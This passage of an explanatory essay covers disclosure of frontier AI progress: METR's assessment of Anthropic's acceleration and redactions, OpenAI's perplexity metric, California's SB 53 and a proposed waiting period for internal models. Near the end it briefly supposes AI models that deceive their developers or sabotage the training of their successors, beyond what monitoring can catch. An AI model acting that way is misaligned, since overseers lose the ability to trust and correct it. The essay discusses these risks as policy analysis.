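The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's models rose on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

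That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed, the results ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa adds that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

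Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks the difference is important, because with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain, so hiding them had concealed a change of pace as well as the level Anthropic had reached.

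METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its original level. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may fail.

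The index also measures only tasks that software or a grader can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts implied. These data suggest that a laboratory can double its pace of progress on benchmarks without doubling the pace at which its models become useful. They do not contradict METR's estimate, because they come from a different company.

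### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table compares the items that Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz report as missing with what METR published on the same subjects.

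| Subject | Published | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace of progress** | Growth on the index and METR's overall estimate | Key intermediate measures |
| **Causes** | AI's estimated share; no faster growth in training compute | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much the methods had improved |
| **Obstacles** | No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months | Details of possible bottlenecks |
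| **Future models** | A significant risk of further acceleration | Forecasts |
| **METR's access** | A summary of the data it saw | A detailed description of the data |

Much of what Anthropic removed would have given rivals information about its methods. A laboratory that knew which improvements had worked, or which shortages Anthropic expected, could plan its own research accordingly. The forecasts, by contrast, concern the capability levels of future models, though they might still help a rival by showing how much Anthropic expected to gain from methods it was already using.

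The published findings also revealed something about methods. Rivals learned that Anthropic had sped up without increasing its training compute any faster than before, probably by having AI do much of the research. This narrows the possible methods, as OpenAI's announcement that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning did. Anthropic had already said that Claude was helping to build its successors, so METR mostly made that claim more credible.

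Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic was still weighing the costs and benefits of the redactions.

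His safety argument is reasonable if rivals are close behind and could use the information. But the same redactions would also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular case. METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same data, and METR acknowledges that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

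Anthropic made one decision that seems unrelated to secrecy about either methods or capability levels. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split. Outsiders would have learned something from the split about the company's priorities, which Bostrom puts under goals in his list of things a developer can be open about.

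### The August risk report

METR also found that Anthropic gave the public a weaker impression of its pace than its own figures supported. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a private version. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

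The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been true at 1.3, and readers could not tell which figure was closer to the actual one. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. An Associated Press article published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

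Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

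In this case, Anthropic disclosed something about its capability level but chose wording that left out the most important part. A secure test of a public model would not have revealed the omission. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic, to its credit, let METR read the private report, and because METR could publish its own conclusion.

### What outside evaluators may publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with some. McCandlish said METR's assessment was a separate project, though he thought it showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

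The terms METR accepted are still the nearest precedent for what embedded evaluators could tell the public. In Brinsa's summary, METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Evaluators need control of their conclusions, because if a company could veto them, the public would hear only favourable ones and could learn little from them. An evaluator with the right to say that a finding depends on redacted evidence can at least warn readers how far they are relying on its word.

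Critics want more disclosure. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He wants Congress to read the full version and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge the evidence without publishing it, as a few congressional leaders did when they learned about the Manhattan Project in 1944. Those leaders had only the War Department's account, whereas a committee today would also have METR's analysis.

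Anthropic could also release some of the removed evidence after a year. It might lose little by doing so, since the general approach behind OpenAI's o1 became public within months. It would lose more by releasing engineering details, which stay useful for longer. If the evidence concerns a fast-growing danger, the public may need it sooner.

None of these arrangements removes the evaluator's dependence on the company. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Evaluators also need people who understand frontier research, and the laboratories want to hire the same people. METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

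### OpenAI's perplexity curve

On 22 November, OpenAI itself published an internal measure of its models' progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set common safety limits.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The developer takes text that the model has not trained on and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

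L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Perplexity is e to the power of L, and lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, L is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

The next table adds the typical probability of the correct token that each score implies, calculated as e to the power of −L. The last two scores come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

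| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI used on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to problems that earlier models had not solved |
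| Future models | 0.68–0.7 | About 50% | Further advances that OpenAI cannot yet specify |

As Pachocki himself points out, small changes in the score accompany very large changes in what the models can do, and nobody could have predicted those changes from the scores. A rival that sees a score of 0.76 knows how well the model predicts text, but needs other evidence to know that the model can solve open problems in mathematics.

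Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He accepted this because he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He also expected AI to speed up research on training, perhaps producing a rush of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Competitors probably learned something about where to invest from the curve OpenAI shared. It covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. A rival that thought pretraining had little more to offer now has a reason to try again. OpenAI attributed the recent gains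 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, but did not publish the methods.

### What perplexity leaves out

The flat part of the curve is also the best evidence that perplexity is an incomplete measure. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mainly because after pretraining the company trained them to reason step by step. Someone who saw only the perplexity scores would have thought OpenAI had almost stopped making progress.

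Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one model divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.9 and 1.0. This difference, which comes only from how the text is divided, is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

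OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of test text.

Developers could solve the token problem by dividing the total by the number of characters in the text, but they would still need a text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used code from its own internal systems, which protects the test from contamination but prevents outsiders from repeating it. A secure enclave might let several developers test their models on the same secret text without revealing their weights.

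Google DeepMind researchers also objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. This is true, but it matters less for Pachocki, who wants to track how much latent ability a model has acquired. He lists several of the other weaknesses in his post.

These weaknesses matter more if governments or companies use the score to set a limit. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. He did not specify a first limit or a date. A developer could stay below such a limit by choosing a test text that its model predicted badly, or by improving the model through later training that the score does not capture. The agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

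OpenAI's disclosure made Anthropic look more secretive. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, even if nobody could compare them with OpenAI's at first, because outsiders would still learn how its models were changing. One commentator suspected that the full version of METR's assessment already contained such scores, but he had no private information.

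Anthropic can defend withholding its training methods more easily than withholding a score of this kind. Rivals would have learned much less from a single curve than from the material on bottlenecks and algorithmic progress that the company removed. The curve would also have let readers compare METR's result with a measure that does not depend on which benchmarks go into an index.

### What the law requires for internal use

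These disclosures were largely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and treats released and internal models differently. A large developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to the office under California's public records law.

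The developer must also publish a general account of how it manages the risks of internal use, but it may redact trade secrets. The law does not require it to announce that an internal model exists or to publish the model's benchmark scores. State officials may therefore know about a danger that is unknown to voters and rival companies, though a summary of risks need not include how capable the model is. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates general-purpose models that a developer places on the European market.

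Amodei now proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. The proposal most relevant to unreleased models is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### A waiting period for internal models

As Patel describes it, the speed limit would bar a laboratory from using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one until a waiting period had passed. The period could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

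Suppose the newest model makes research twice as fast as the previous one, and a laboratory using it would need four months to build the next generation. If a rule makes the laboratory use the older model for the first three months, it does only a month and a half's worth of work in that time and needs another two and a half months to finish. The project takes five and a half months instead of four, which is 38 per cent longer. If the newest model could do the whole job in one month, the laboratory would finish in two months with the older model, before the waiting period ended and without using the newest model at all. That project would take 100 per cent longer, so the rule slows development most when AI-driven progress is fastest.

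The main practical difficulty is enforcement. Staff at AI companies use models for ordinary programming as well as research, and someone would have to decide which uses help develop a successor. An embedded evaluator with access to internal records might catch large violations, but probably not every engineer who asks the new model for advice. The rule would also slow only the developers it bound. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he can support a wait only as long as the lead over those states allows.

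The public would not learn anything from the waiting period alone either, because a laboratory could keep a model secret for 90 days and then use it to build the next one, still in secret. Patel would therefore allow a developer to use a model to build its successor only after the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks public use would expose faults in the models, alert governments to what was coming and make it harder for the leading company to concentrate power. His proposal goes further than Kokotajlo's, which would open the models only to outside researchers.

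Patel argues that employees who think their models are too dangerous to release should be even more worried about using them to build stronger ones. He reasons that if monitoring cannot catch a model helping a user make a biological weapon, it cannot reliably catch one sabotaging the training of its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

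This argument works better for some dangers than for others. A model that deceives its developers is dangerous wherever it runs, and probably most dangerous inside a laboratory. But a model that obeys everyone may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted employees and very dangerous with millions of users, some of whom want to make weapons. A developer could therefore fix the deception and still have good reason not to release the model. Patel partly allows for this by letting companies add safeguards to the public version. In his example, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for internal AI research only if Fable, the publicly released version, were also available. But the stronger those safeguards are, the less people can learn from the public version about what the internal one can do.

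A public release would also let rivals use the model's outputs for distillation. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do frontier AI research, to keep foreign competitors from using them to build their next models during the 90 days. These refusals would not prevent distillation, which needs only ordinary answers about mathematics or programming. A foreign company outside the rule could use the distilled model immediately, while the original developer was still waiting to use its own.
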